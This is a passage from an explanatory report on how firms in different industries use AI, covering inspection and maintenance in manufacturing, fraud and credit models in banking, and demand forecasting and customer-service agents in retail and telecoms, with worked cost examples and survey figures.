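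In *AI in the Enterprise*, Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026) did a similar study of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office programs. Requests for information and requests to improve existing text made up almost 60% of prompts. The researchers also compared the activities in about 17,500 conversations from each of three industries (banking, manufacturing and consulting) with the work that employees in that industry do. Almost half of the activities in consulting were missing from Copilot use, though some may have been uncommon rather than absent, because the researchers excluded very rare activities. Bank employees used Copilot less than expected to check the quality or accuracy of data, an important part of a bank's work. Each industry was represented by only 5 to 11 companies, all of which already used Copilot heavily.

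Both studies are likely to miss core uses. An insurer that wants a model to read every claim letter would probably connect the model to its claims system through an API, which lets one program call another. Chatterji and colleagues counted neither API use nor applications that firms had built themselves. Counts and colleagues covered only Copilot's chat, leaving out features such as the button that summarises an email thread. One would expect to find short, varied office tasks in chat. Microsoft and OpenAI also have an interest in showing that their products are useful for everything. Microsoft staff wrote the Copilot study, and the five people who wrote the ChatGPT study were all OpenAI employees or paid contractors. But the Census results on writing and document analysis are similar, and they don't come from a company selling AI.

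### Whether core uses will follow

The spread of generative AI through office work may have permanently weakened the link between an industry and the AI it uses, because one model now serves many functions. The change may instead be temporary, if firms began with easy uses and will reach their core functions later.

General-purpose models let firms use AI without having their own data to analyse. A plumber with no customer data, for example, can now use AI to write an advertisement. Firms still need suitable staff, but the kind they need can depend on the technology. *Who Adopts AI?*, a study of Danish firms, links machine learning and similar technologies to workforces with scientific and technical degrees, but generative AI to workforces with university degrees in other subjects. It also finds that firms use machine learning and language processing across many functions, but use other advanced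 technologies only in specific operational areas. The link between a firm's industry and the AI it uses therefore seems to have weakened for some technologies but not for others.

Some evidence also suggests that core uses come later. According to Goldschlag, the share of American firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from 4.6% at the beginning of 2024 to 10% in September 2025. Organisations that had adopted ChatGPT Enterprise by June 2025 were generating roughly four times as much text with it by March 2026, though more text need not mean more core use. Core uses may take longer because, according to Castellacci, an application that is new to a firm's market requires more reorganisation than a standard one, and its benefits can be harder to demonstrate. Because Chatterji and colleagues examined tasks only six months after adoption, their comparison of industries would miss uses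 that take longer to develop.

However, easy office uses did not come first everywhere. Carmakers had robots long before they had chatbots, and French manufacturers in 2020 and 2022 used AI mostly in production. The pattern changed afterwards partly because the users changed. The EU's adoption rate rose so much after 2021 that at least three in five of the 2025 users were probably new. If most of them started with an office chatbot, the average would shift towards support functions even if no factory gave up its inspection cameras. Generative AI could be adding to the older, specialised uses rather than replacing them.

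The most common uses of AI are not necessarily the most productive. *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026) found that image recognition and process automation had the strongest links with labour productivity in European data from 2021 to 2025, even though text analysis was the most common technology by 2025. This may be because more productive firms can more easily afford cameras and automation. But if the link is even partly causal, firms have a reason to adopt these technologies as well as office chatbots.

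The best test would follow the same firms for several years to see whether those that first used AI in marketing later used it in what they sell. Current evidence suggests that the answer differs by industry. In professional services, where text is often the product, general models already appear to do core work. In manufacturing and construction, office staff can adopt these models widely without anyone finding a use for them on the production line or building site, so core uses there will depend more on other capabilities and other data.

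A firm can adapt a general AI model to its work by giving it internal documents. Castellacci describes how KPMG, a professional services firm, bought an assistant from the software company SAP in 2025 and gave it 200,000 pages of documentation from past work moving clients to new software. Coding errors fell by half, and consultants reported saving around ninety minutes a day. Competitors could buy the same assistant, but they would not have KPMG's records of which changes had caused trouble before. It is hard to tell how common such uses are, because only four of the 44 studies that Castellacci reviewed recorded what firms used AI for.

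## Manufacturing: robots, machine vision and machine data

Most of a factory's work is physical, though it can use a chatbot for advertisements and emails like any other firm. On the factory floor, AI is mainly used to find defective parts, predict when machines will break down, and guide robots. Factories have much of the data needed for these uses. Yet in 2021 fewer than a quarter of American plants used any AI, and many of those that did seem to have become less productive at first.

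### Finding defective parts

Visual inspection is computer vision applied to quality control. The manufacturer collects pictures of good and defective parts, and workers label each picture. A model learns from them to score new parts between 0 and 1, with higher scores for parts that look more like the defective ones. A camera then photographs every part on the conveyor. If a part's score is above a chosen threshold, a mechanical arm pushes it off the line, and a worker checks it by hand.

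The system misses defects if the threshold is high and rejects good parts if it is low. The best setting depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose a factory makes 10,000 metal brackets a day, of which 100 are defective. Checking a rejected bracket by hand costs $2, and the worker always judges correctly. The last two columns show the total daily cost if each defective bracket that reaches a customer costs the factory $50 or $500.

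| Threshold | Defects caught | Defects missed | Good brackets rejected | Daily cost at $50 per missed defect | Daily cost at $500 per missed defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 70 | 30 | 20 | $1,680 | $15,180 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 200 | $1,080 | $5,580 |
| 0.2 | 98 | 2 | 1,500 | $3,296 | $4,196 |

At $50 per missed defect, the middle threshold is cheapest, even though 200 of the 290 brackets it rejects are good. If the bracket holds a brake and a missed defect costs $500, the lowest threshold is cheapest. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 catches eight more defects but adds 1,308 manual checks, so it saves money only if a missed defect costs more than $327. Two factories with the same camera and model can therefore be right to choose different thresholds.

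### Predicting breakdowns

Predictive maintenance applies predictive AI to machines. Sensors record a machine's vibration, temperature and power use, which often change before a part fails. A worn bearing, for example, tends to vibrate more than a new one. A model trained on records from before earlier breakdowns estimates the chance that the machine will fail before its next planned stop, and a planner decides whether to bring the repair forward. If an early repair costs $2,000 and a sudden breakdown costs $20,000, the repair is worthwhile once the chance of failure is above 10%. In practice the figure would be somewhat different, because an early repair also wastes some of the old part's useful life.

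The usual difficulty in predicting breakdowns is having too few to learn from. A well-run factory replaces parts before they fail, so it may have years of sensor readings but only a handful of failures. One workaround is to train the model on normal operation and have it flag unusual readings, although many of these turn out to be harmless. Another is to pool the records of many identical machines, which is easier for the machine's maker or a company with many plants than for a single small factory.

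### Guiding robots

A conventional robot arm repeats a stored path, so every part has to arrive in exactly the same place. Factories often build special holders to position the parts. If the robot has a camera, computer vision can find the part and work out which way it is facing, and the robot's controller can adjust the path to match. The robot can then pick jumbled parts out of a bin. In such systems, AI usually only interprets the images, and conventional software plans the movement.

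Learned control uses AI for the movement as well. Engineers train a model on human demonstrations or by trial and error in simulation, and the model turns camera images directly into movements. This could help robots handle cables, fabrics and other things that bend in ways that are hard to program for. But a production line repeats an operation thousands of times a day, so even a robot that succeeds 99% of the time would cause frequent stoppages.

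Robot sales are a poor measure of how common either kind of AI is. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted about 542,000 industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024, more than half of them in China. That total includes arms that repeat a fixed path and use no AI.

### Why most plants still used no AI

Factories suit these applications partly because they repeat the same operations, which produces thousands of nearly identical examples. The lighting and camera stay fixed, so differences between two pictures mostly reflect differences between the parts. Many machines also already record data for their own controls.

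Even so, AI was uncommon in American factories in 2021. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a mandatory Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 plants and found that 22.8% used any AI. Plant managers most often gave cost as the barrier (43% of plants), followed by a lack of applicable uses (28%) and a lack of expertise (12%), according to a longer working paper, *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Only 1% named uncertainty about regulation.

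A lack of digital records was probably not the main obstacle. In the same survey, 91% of plants kept at least some of their production information in digital form, and 65% used predictive analytics (statistical or algorithm-based forecasting, counted separately from AI). Digital records don't always suit the task, since a spreadsheet of monthly output doesn't help train an inspection camera. But many plants seem to have had data and still seen no use for AI that justified the cost.

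That calculation depends partly on how much a plant produces. Training an inspection model costs roughly the same whether it will check a thousand parts or a million, so the cost per part falls as volume rises. McElheran and colleagues contrast high-volume plants with job shops, which make small batches or single items to order. A job shop rarely makes the same part often enough to train a machine-vision system, let alone recover the cost. Because manufacturing includes both job shops and car plants, knowing a firm's industry gives only a rough idea of which AI will suit it.

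Organisation seems to matter too. AI use was higher in plants that monitored production closely and in those that spent more on cloud computing, but it was no higher in plants with more of their own computer equipment. McElheran and colleagues conclude that earlier productivity did not predict AI use. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Productivity and Uptake in Firms, the 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) summarises the research as showing that plants with higher productivity in 2019 were less likely to use AI by 2021. This slightly overstates the result, because the estimate in the working paper is significant only at the 10% level.

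The 22.8% figure is far higher than the rate in the Census Bureau's fortnightly survey, in which under 5% of manufacturers were using AI to produce goods or services as late as September 2025. Much of the difference probably comes from the questions. The plant survey had separate questions about six functions, including maintenance and quality control, and about specific technologies such as machine vision. A manager who would not describe the plant as "using AI" might remember that the maintenance software does. When McElheran and colleagues counted only the specific technologies, the rate fell to 12.6%. The plant survey also counted plants, while the fortnightly survey counts businesses, so a company with 50 plants carries more weight in the plant survey.

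### The productivity J-curve

Plants that did adopt AI often had a difficult start. In a productivity J-curve, a new technology first lowers productivity and later raises it above its original level. Suppose a plant installs software that finds the best speed and temperature for a production line by trying different settings. Some settings will be worse than the old ones, so the plant loses output during the trials. The plant may also keep its old line running as a backup, or hold more half-finished goods in case something goes wrong.

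McElheran and colleagues looked for this pattern in the 2021 plant survey and in records of about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2021. They combined each plant's or firm's answers about AI into an index of AI use. The results below are for an increase of one standard deviation in that index. Total factor productivity is output relative to all of a plant's main inputs, including labour and equipment.

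| Comparison | Result for one standard deviation more AI use |
|---|---|
| Similar plants in 2021 | 1.3% lower total factor productivity |
| Plants in 2021 whose AI use depended on having expertise | 44% lower total factor productivity |
| The same firms in 2012 and 2017 | about 2% lower productivity |
| Firms already using AI in 2017, followed to 2021 | 0.8% more growth in employment, 0.5% in revenue and 0.3% in labour productivity |

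The 44% figure needs the most care. A simple comparison of plants can hide losses from AI, because well-run plants may be both more productive and more likely to adopt it. McElheran and colleagues therefore used an instrumental variable, something that affects whether a plant uses AI but should not affect its productivity in any other way. Their instrument was whether the plant's manager had named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier. Plants whose managers had not named it used slightly more AI, and the researchers attributed any related difference in productivity to that extra use.

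The result applies only to plants whose AI use depended on having that expertise, about 3% of the sample. They were much less likely than the average plant to be highly digitised, so they were probably badly prepared. Their estimated loss of profit was about $11 million, roughly the average surveyed plant's entire profit. The estimate is also imprecise, as its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 13% to a loss of about 65%.

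Another reason for doubt is that each manager seems to have given only one main answer, since the shares naming each barrier add up to almost exactly 100%. If so, most of the plants counted as having enough expertise were those whose managers named cost or a lack of uses instead. A plant that is short of money may be unproductive for reasons unrelated to AI, which would exaggerate the loss. A check by McElheran and colleagues partly answers this objection. In job shops and single-plant firms, managers' answers about expertise made no significant difference to AI use or productivity, as one would expect if the answers affect productivity only through AI. The losses are therefore probably real, but 44% is a poor guide to what a typical factory should expect.

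McElheran and colleagues put the loss at 68% among plants at least 25 years old and found no significant loss among younger ones. Old plants that adopted AI also tended to abandon management practices that had worked well, such as having workers review performance figures and making sure that everyone knew the production targets. In the latest version of the study, this accounts for roughly half of the old plants' loss. In a draft from April 2025, the share was about a third, based on the same estimates. The shares differ because the latest version compares percentages, while the draft compared logarithms. A third is the better figure because successive percentage losses multiply rather than add.

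Continuous-flow plants, which make large volumes of a few products, had smaller losses that were not clearly different from zero. This fits the idea that AI works best where production is predictable. Firms trying to enter new markets also lost less than others. Large companies may have had another advantage, because plants that did not use AI were more productive when other plants in the same company did.

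Using the same instrumental variable, McElheran and colleagues found that AI use also led to more half-finished goods, more robots and fewer workers, which suggests that the losses came from reorganising production and not only from measurement error. The fall in employment may not last, since firms that had adopted AI by 2017 later added workers faster than other manufacturers.

The evidence for the later gains is weaker than the evidence for the early losses. Compared with similar firms, those that used more AI in 2017 had lost about 2.6% of their sales since 2012, and their extra revenue growth by 2021 was only about 0.5%, roughly a fifth of the loss. The comparison also leaves out firms that closed before 2021, some perhaps because their AI investments failed. Young firms did better, with labour productivity growing by up to about 2% more. The data show a fall followed by faster growth,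 but not yet that the average manufacturer ended up ahead. They also cover only AI from before 2022, and newer systems may be cheaper and easier to install.

### Production or marketing?

Survey results seem to conflict on what manufacturers mainly use AI for. In the EU in 2021, manufacturers that used AI named production processes most often as a use for it. But in May 2026, Hufbauer and Zhang of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, an American think tank, concluded from US data that manufacturers use AI mainly in sales and marketing.

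The two findings are compatible, because marketing can overtake production without production's share of AI users falling. In the EU in 2021, 40% of manufacturers that used AI used it in production, and the American answers before and after the Census Bureau changed its wording imply roughly the same share in 2025. American manufacturers that use AI therefore seem about as likely to use it in production as European ones were, but more likely to use it in marketing.

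Generative AI is the most likely reason marketing moved ahead, since the EU figures date from before ChatGPT made it easy to use AI in marketing without customer data. Although Garcia Luna reports that the share of American manufacturers using AI to produce goods or services more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, marketing could still move ahead because it needed no new equipment.

Firm size probably adds to the difference, because only the American survey includes firms with fewer than ten workers. In France, Calvino and Fontanelli found that larger firms were more likely to use AI in production and logistics, where the technology may come built into physical equipment. Commercial and office use depended more on whether a firm already had other digital tools. A workshop with eight employees is therefore more likely to use AI for advertisements than to buy an inspection system. A survey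 that included the largest manufacturers and weighted firms by output would probably rank production higher. The plant survey that McElheran and colleagues used cannot test this, because marketing was not among the six functions it covered.

The spread of generative AI has also changed how manufacturing compares with other industries. According to *A.I. Adoption in America* (2024), manufacturing and information had the highest adoption rates in the US in 2017, at roughly 12% each. By the winter of 2025–26, the rate was nearly 40% in information but about 12% in manufacturing, which was below the national average. The survey questions differed between the two dates, so the similar figures for manufacturing do not show that AI use in factories stayed the same.

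Manufacturers expected to catch up a little. Goldschlag reports that, under the new wording, they predicted their use of AI would rise by about 5 to 6 percentage points within six months. Much of that increase could come from their offices, since a chatbot subscription requires no cameras, labelled examples of defects or changes to the production line.

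## Banking and insurance: prediction, documents and rule-based software

Banks and insurers have had data suited to predictive AI for decades. Their main work is deciding which risks to take, and their records of loans and insurance policies show how earlier decisions turned out. A bank eventually learns which borrowers stopped paying and which customers disputed a payment, without having to pay workers to label the cases, as a factory does with pictures of defective parts. Crisanto, Leuterio and colleagues note in *Regulating AI in the financial sector* that financial firms have used AI for many years, notably for fraud detection, underwriting and customer chatbots.

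### Fraud detection

When a customer pays by card, the bank's software collects facts about the payment, such as the amount, shop and location, and compares them with the customer's usual spending. A model trained on past payments, each marked as genuine or fraudulent, uses this information to score how likely the payment is to be fraudulent. The software lets low-scoring payments through and blocks those with the highest scores. It refers the payments in between to an investigator or asks the customer to confirm them.

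Very few payments are fraudulent, so even a good model raises mostly false alarms. Suppose a bank handles a million payments a day, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its model flags 90% of the fraudulent payments and only 1% of the genuine ones. That makes 900 correct alerts and 9,990 false ones, so about 11 in every 12 alerts are false. If one payment in 100 were fraudulent instead of one in 1,000, almost half of the same model's alerts would be correct.

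False alarms also make up most of the cost. In the table below, checking an alert costs $5 and always gives the right answer, and each missed fraud costs the bank $100.

| Model | Frauds caught | False alarms | Cost of checks | Cost of missed fraud | Total daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 900 | 9,990 | $54,450 | $10,000 | $64,450 |
| Half as many missed frauds | 950 | 9,990 | $54,700 | $5,000 | $59,700 |
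| Half as many false alarms | 900 | 4,995 | $29,475 | $10,000 | $39,475 |

Halving the missed frauds saves $4,750 a day, while halving the false alarms saves $24,975. Halving the missed frauds would save more only if each one cost the bank more than about $505. These figures understate the harm from false alarms, because a customer whose genuine payment fails may use another bank's card next time.

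In mid-2025 the European Central Bank (ECB) held workshops with 13 large banks, ten of which used AI to detect fraud. According to the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), the banks reported fewer false alarms, higher accuracy and lower fraud losses, though the ECB did not check these reports. Most used established methods such as gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. No bank let a model keep learning after deployment. This keeps the model stable and easier to audit, but it may miss new kinds of fraud until the bank retrains it.

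### Credit scoring and underwriting

A lender trains a credit-scoring model on past loans, using what it knew about each borrower when it made the loan, such as income and existing debts, and whether the borrower repaid. The model then estimates each new applicant's probability of default, which helps the lender decide whether to lend and at what interest rate. Small gains in accuracy can be worth a lot. If a repaid loan earns $800 and a default costs $6,000, one default cancels the profit from 7.5 repaid loans.

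Insurance underwriting is similar, except that the insurer has to predict the size of claims as well as their likelihood. If a driver has a 5% chance of making a claim this year, and such claims average $4,000, the expected cost is $200. The insurer adds its expenses and a profit margin to set the premium.

Banks in the ECB's workshops mostly used credit-scoring models to support human decision-makers, although some automated decisions on small retail loans. Banks interpreted human involvement differently, and at some it meant only that an employee would explain the decision if the customer asked.

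AI seems to be less common in credit scoring than in fraud detection. Of about 110 large euro-area banks, roughly 15 had reported using it for credit scoring and 38 for fraud detection. These totals are estimates based on the workshop banks. The ten that used AI for credit scoring made up about two-thirds of the large banks reporting that use, and the ten that used it for fraud detection made up about a quarter. The gap may partly reflect what banks count as AI. Lenders have long scored applicants with logistic regression, an older statistical method. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) notes that it is unclear whether the EU's AI Act treats this method as AI.

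Singh and colleagues list lower default rates among the benefits of AI in lending, but also report that banks struggle to put a financial value on those benefits. One difficulty is that a bank never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. If a bank refuses more people after adopting a new model and defaults fall, it may have turned away good borrowers along with bad ones. A fairer test would randomly assign similar applications to the old and new models and compare the profits, counting the interest lost on refused loans.

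### Claim letters and old computer systems

Insurers and banks also receive large numbers of documents, which they can process by combining text analysis with RPA. A letter about a burst pipe, for example, might go through five steps:

1. Software converts the scanned letter into text.
2. A text-analysis model recognises it as a home-insurance claim and extracts the policy number, the date, the cause of the damage and the amount claimed.
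3. Fixed rules check these fields, for example by confirming that the policy was in force on that date.
4. If a field is missing or the model is unsure of it, a clerk corrects it.
5. An RPA script enters the fields in the claims system.

The fifth step is needed because many old systems cannot exchange data with newer ones. An insurer that has bought two competitors may have three claims systems, all holding policies that will run for years. Replacing them is expensive and risky. RPA works through their existing screens, so nobody has to change the systems, but a script can fail when someone moves a button.

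High volumes and fixed rules make the scripts worth writing. If a bank receives 2,000 changes of address a day and each takes a clerk three minutes, a script can save 100 hours of work a day. Newer firms have less need for this kind of software. Cometa's *Fintech and traditional banks* describes the lack of old IT systems as an advantage of online-only banks.

Many firms outside finance also have old systems and repetitive office work, which may be why, in Stanford HAI's figures, RPA was about as common in professional services and in high tech and telecoms as in finance.

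### Language models and agents

Language models can now do much of the reading in the second step. An older text-analysis model often needs hundreds of labelled letters to learn which fields to extract, while a language model can work from a written description of those fields. It can also summarise a long contract or draft a reply to the customer. The insurer still needs the checks in the third and fourth steps, because a language model can produce a plausible policy number that is not in the letter.

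Generative AI makes up 56% of the AI systems that British financial firms report, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The figure comes from the latest survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulate the industry, published on 26 October 2026. The survey covered 196 firms, including banks, insurers and investment firms, of which 105 completed the full questionnaire. DIGIT also reports that 86% of the firms used AI and that operations and IT was the largest area of use, with about 31% of systems.

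Foundation models, the large general models behind most generative AI, made up only 17% of uses in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), which covered 118 firms. The two surveys had different respondents and used different categories, so the increase is only approximate. A count of systems also doesn't measure how much each one does, since a tool that summarises meetings counts the same as a fraud model that scores every payment.

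The survey also covered agents, AI systems that can carry out a series of steps in other programs. Of the firms that completed the full questionnaire, 80% had deployed agents, most often for office productivity and coding, but few let them act freely.

| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support people's decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within preset rules | 46% |
| Act alone, except where a person must approve | 22% |
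| Start and complete actions with little live supervision | 2% |

The 2% is about two firms. The agents that act within preset rules are the most similar to RPA, and some may have replaced it. An agent can often keep working after a screen change that would stop an RPA script. But a script does the same thing every time, so a bank that only needs to copy an address from one system to another has little reason to switch.

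A worldwide survey also suggests that internal uses of AI are more common. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, 79% of respondents were at least piloting AI for process automation and 75% for software engineering, compared with 58% for fraud detection. These figures probably overstate how much firms rely on AI, because they include pilots. More than half of the respondents spent under $100,000 a year on AI, yet described their use of generative AI and agents as mature.

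The ranking does not show that banks started with office work, because not every firm in such a survey makes loans or has much fraud to detect. Large European banks seem to have started with credit risk and fraud detection. Pedro Machado of the ECB, whose speech appears in iason's *Regulatory/Supervisory Pills* (2026), called these the traditional uses of AI, which has since spread to IT operations, legal analysis and customer service. By October 2026 nearly nine in ten large euro-area banks used generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). Yet none of the 13 banks in the ECB's 2025 workshops used it for credit scoring or fraud detection. Generative AI therefore seems to have made banks' use of AI more like that of other industries without replacing the older models in banks' core functions.

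Most of the workshop banks built their credit and fraud models themselves, partly because they already had the skills and wanted to keep their data confidential. Few banks could build a large language model, so they tend to get these from outside suppliers. In the British survey, suppliers provided 39% of all AI systems. Their share of the systems that firms considered highly material rose from 35% in 2024 to 53%.

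### Rules on models and credit decisions

Financial regulators had rules for statistical models long before generative AI. In its principles on model risk, for example, the Bank of England expects banks to keep a list of their models, have each one tested by people who did not build it, and monitor those in use. Testing is fairly straightforward for credit scoring, because testers can compare predicted defaults with actual ones. A summary of a contract is harder to test, because it can be wrong in many ways and there is no single correct version to compare it with.

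Firms say this kind of checking slows them down. The Bank of England met with banks and insurers in late 2025 to find out what was holding back their use of AI. Financial Institutions News' *BoE publishes summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that firms generally supported the regulators' approach and saw no need for more detailed rules. But their own second-line risk functions, the departments that independently check what the rest of the firm does, remained cautious about AI. RegAlert's *Summary of AI Roundtables* (2026) also lists traditional model-testing methods as a cause of delay. The way firms apply the rules seems to cause at least as much of the delay as the rules do.

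Lenders may also have to explain their decisions. American law entitles people who are refused credit to specific reasons, such as too much existing debt. A simple scoring formula makes the reasons easy to find, because each input adds or subtracts a known number of points. If the model combines hundreds of decision trees, the lender needs another method to estimate how much each input contributed. Most of the workshop banks said they could explain their models in detail, but they disagreed about what counted as an explanation.

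The EU's AI Act also requires high-risk systems to have detailed documentation, suitable training data and human oversight. It classes credit scoring of individuals as high-risk, along with risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, but exempts the detection of financial fraud. In November 2025 the ECB said most provisions would take effect in August 2026 for new or significantly changed systems. But that same month, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring.

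These rules do not fully explain why banks kept generative AI out of their core decisions. The workshop banks did not use it for credit scoring because of development time, cost and doubts about its trustworthiness. They also did not use it for fraud detection, where they expected the AI Act to have less effect. A simpler explanation is that both tasks mostly use tables of numbers and categories, which decision trees handle well and with little computing power.

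Rules and caution probably matter more for agents, which could make payments or approve claims if firms let them. In the British survey, no more than 9% of firms expected to use agents for any such task, including executing trades, within a year. But 34% were using or planning to use them for automated messages to customers, where mistakes are usually easier to correct.

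## Retail and telecoms: forecasting demand and answering customers

Retailers and telecoms companies, like banks, hold large records of what their customers do, but they use them differently. A supermarket can use predictive AI to decide how many sandwiches to order for tomorrow, while a phone company can use virtual agents to answer the thousands of people who want to know why their bill went up. Retailers get questions too, and some of the best evidence on automated answers comes from an online marketplace.

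### Ordering stock

Demand forecasting estimates how much of each product customers will want, often for each shop and each day. A model learns from past sales and from things that may have affected them, such as the weekday, the weather and the price. Other software turns the forecast into an order, allowing for the stock already on the shelf.

Suppose a shop buys fresh sandwiches for $2, sells them for $5 and throws away any left at closing. Customers want 140 on a warm day and 60 on a cold one. Over ten days, five warm and five cold, the shop can either order the same number every morning or follow a forecast that is wrong on one warm day and one cold day.

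| Daily order | Sandwiches bought | Sandwiches wasted | Sales missed | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 600 | 0 | 400 | $1,800 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 200 | 200 | $2,000 |
| 140 | 1,400 | 400 | 0 | $2,200 |
| 140 or 60, following the forecast | 1,000 | 80 | 80 | $2,600 |

With a fixed order, the shop can only reduce waste by running out more often. Compared with ordering 100 sandwiches a day, using the forecast cuts waste and missed sales by 60% each, while the shop buys the same number of sandwiches overall.

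The best order size also depends on the profit margin. If a shop earns $3 on an extra sandwich that sells and loses $2 on one that doesn't, another sandwich is worth ordering whenever the chance of selling it is above 40%. A shop with high margins may therefore be right to order so much that it throws away a lot of food, even with a good forecast.

Sales records can understate demand when a product sells out. If a shop stocks 100 sandwiches on a warm day and customers want 140, the till records only 100 sales. A model trained on those records will keep ordering too few unless it also has data on when the shelf was empty.

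### Recommendations and prices

A recommender system ranks products by how likely a particular customer is to buy them. One common method compares purchase histories. If 30% of the people who bought a tent also bought a sleeping mat, compared with 2% of all customers, a web shop will show the mat to the next person who buys a tent. The method needs data on many purchases, and it cannot recommend a product that nobody has bought yet. Counting the sales of recommended products overstates the benefit, because some customers would have bought the mat anyway. A fairer test hides the recommendations from a random group of customers and compares their spending with that of customers who see them.

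Retailers can set prices using a model that estimates how many units they would sell at each price. Suppose a lamp costs the retailer $6 and sells 100 units a week at $10 or 120 at $9. The lower price increases sales but cuts weekly profit from $400 to $360, and it would raise profit only if sales reached 134. Past sales are a poor guide to such effects if the retailer usually cuts prices before Christmas, when people buy more anyway, because the model may attribute the seasonal increase to the discount. Varying prices at random between shops gives better data, though customers may resent it.

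In 2019 McKinsey asked companies which uses of AI had raised their revenue. In marketing and sales, respondents most often named pricing, predicting who was likely to buy, and customer-service analytics. In supply-chain management, they often named sales and demand forecasting. The answers came from all industries and relied on managers' judgement, so they don't show how much a typical retailer gains.

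### From phone menus to language models

Interactive voice response (IVR), the phone menu where callers press 1 for billing, is telecoms companies' older alternative to a virtual agent. It follows a decision tree written in advance. *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) points out that this keeps calls within the company's rules but frustrates callers.

A virtual agent built on a language model lets the caller explain the problem instead. Suppose a customer says that the internet keeps cutting out and that this month's bill is too high. The model identifies a fault and a billing question from a transcript of the call. After checking the caller's identity, the agent uses software tools to look up the account and test the line. It restarts the router, asks whether the connection works, and explains that a discount has ended. If the customer wants a larger refund than the agent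 may grant, it passes the call and a summary to a person. AT&T's virtual assistants can also draw on up to 60 days of a customer's history, according to Google Cloud, which supplies the technology.

Answering customers well depends largely on recognising what they are asking for and when to hand over. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes a language-model agent that sorts customers' requests in a regulated business. In simulated cases, it classified requests up to 30.6% more accurately than the older system. More than 90% of its handovers were correct, and it made more than 90% of the handovers it should have made.

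Unlike menus, language models can skip a step, such as checking identity before changing an account. Balaji and colleagues compared two ways of preventing this. One gave the model all the rules at once. The other used ordinary software to keep track of the rules and gave the model one step at a time, with only the tools for that step. A conversation scored zero if the model left out a tool, added one or used them in the wrong order. In simulated telecoms conversations, GPT-4o scored 0.42 out of 1 with all the rules at once and 0.65 with one step at a time. Newer models would probably do better at both. The design that scored higher still used a decision tree. Observe.AI, where the researchers work, reports that its clients use this design for more than 6,000 calls a day.

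Deutsche Telekom is replacing its phone menus with AI agents. *'It's goosebumps'* (Dina, 2026) reports a talk by Kartik Sheth, the company's chief AI officer, who said that callers in some countries no longer reach a menu. AI agents restart routers and explain high bills, while complex calls go to people. When the company introduces AI for a new kind of call, the agent handles no more than 20% of those calls at first and 40% within a couple of months. Going further is much harder because the remaining calls often combine several problems. The company's older systems also slow things down because they were not built for AI agents. Engineers had to add adapters, and restarting a router can take up to a minute.

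### AI that advises the person answering

Companies can also give AI to the employees who answer customers. Verizon, an American phone company, has an assistant that searches the company's internal documents for staff. Mobile World Live reports that 28,000 customer-care workers use it, as do staff in Verizon's shops.

The best-known evidence on AI tools for customer support comes from business software rather than retail or telecoms. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 support workers for a company that sells such software to small American firms. An assistant based on GPT-3, an early language model, suggested replies during text chats, and workers could edit or ignore them.

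The company introduced the assistant gradually, mostly between autumn 2020 and early 2021. The researchers could therefore compare workers who had it with workers who did not yet have it, and each worker's results before and after getting it. Access raised problems solved per hour by 15%, from about 2.0 to 2.3. The estimate would have been 24% without adjusting for differences between workers, partly because those who received the assistant were already faster.

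The gain was about 30% for less skilled and less experienced workers. Workers with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as those with more than six months' experience without it. The most skilled workers gained little, and the quality of their chats fell slightly. A likely explanation is that the model had learned from the best workers' conversations and passed on their methods to novices. Workers seem to have retained some of what they learned, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that they remained more productive than before they had the assistant, even during outages.

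A similar assistant had a much smaller effect in retail. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial from early 2024 at Taobao, an online marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. About half of the 5,940 support workers in the trial received an assistant that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. Access shortened chats by 1.1%, compared with 8.5% at the software company, and raised customer ratings by 0.04 on a five-point scale. It had no significant effect on how many customers returned with the same problem within three days.

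The work itself explains the difference better than low use or inexperience does. A Taobao chat took less than eight minutes on average and followed standard procedures for refunds and exchanges, while a software chat took about 40 minutes, much of it spent working out what was wrong. Telecoms billing questions are probably closer to the Taobao chats, and fault calls closer to the software chats. Low use explains part of the difference, since Taobao workers used the suggestions in only about a fifth of chats, but Ni and colleagues estimate that using them in every chat would still have saved only 4.1% of the time. All the Taobao workers had been in the job for less than a year, so going by the software study, they should have gained more. In both studies, the best workers' service got worse.

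### AI that finishes the conversation

Company statements about full automation are often hard to interpret. Google Cloud (2026) announced in August that its platform handles most of the calls and chats that Verizon receives from consumers. The announcement does not give the share that the platform resolves without a person. A call may count as handled even if the platform only asks what is wrong and then transfers the caller.

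*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a second randomised trial at Taobao, run in August 2024. The trial followed 647 support workers, 302 of whom supervised an AI system that dealt with customers itself. Alibaba let the system take only standard requests, about 6% of all chats. The system finished 35% of the chats it took, or roughly 2% of all chats, and the workers took over the other 65%.

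Standard chats became 16.8% shorter, and customers were no more likely to return with the same problem within a week. But the ratings they gave fell by 0.41 points out of five. The results depended heavily on how a chat ended.

| How the chat ended | Share of the AI's chats | Length | Rating | Customers returning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI finished alone | 35% | 65% shorter | 0.86 lower | no clear change |
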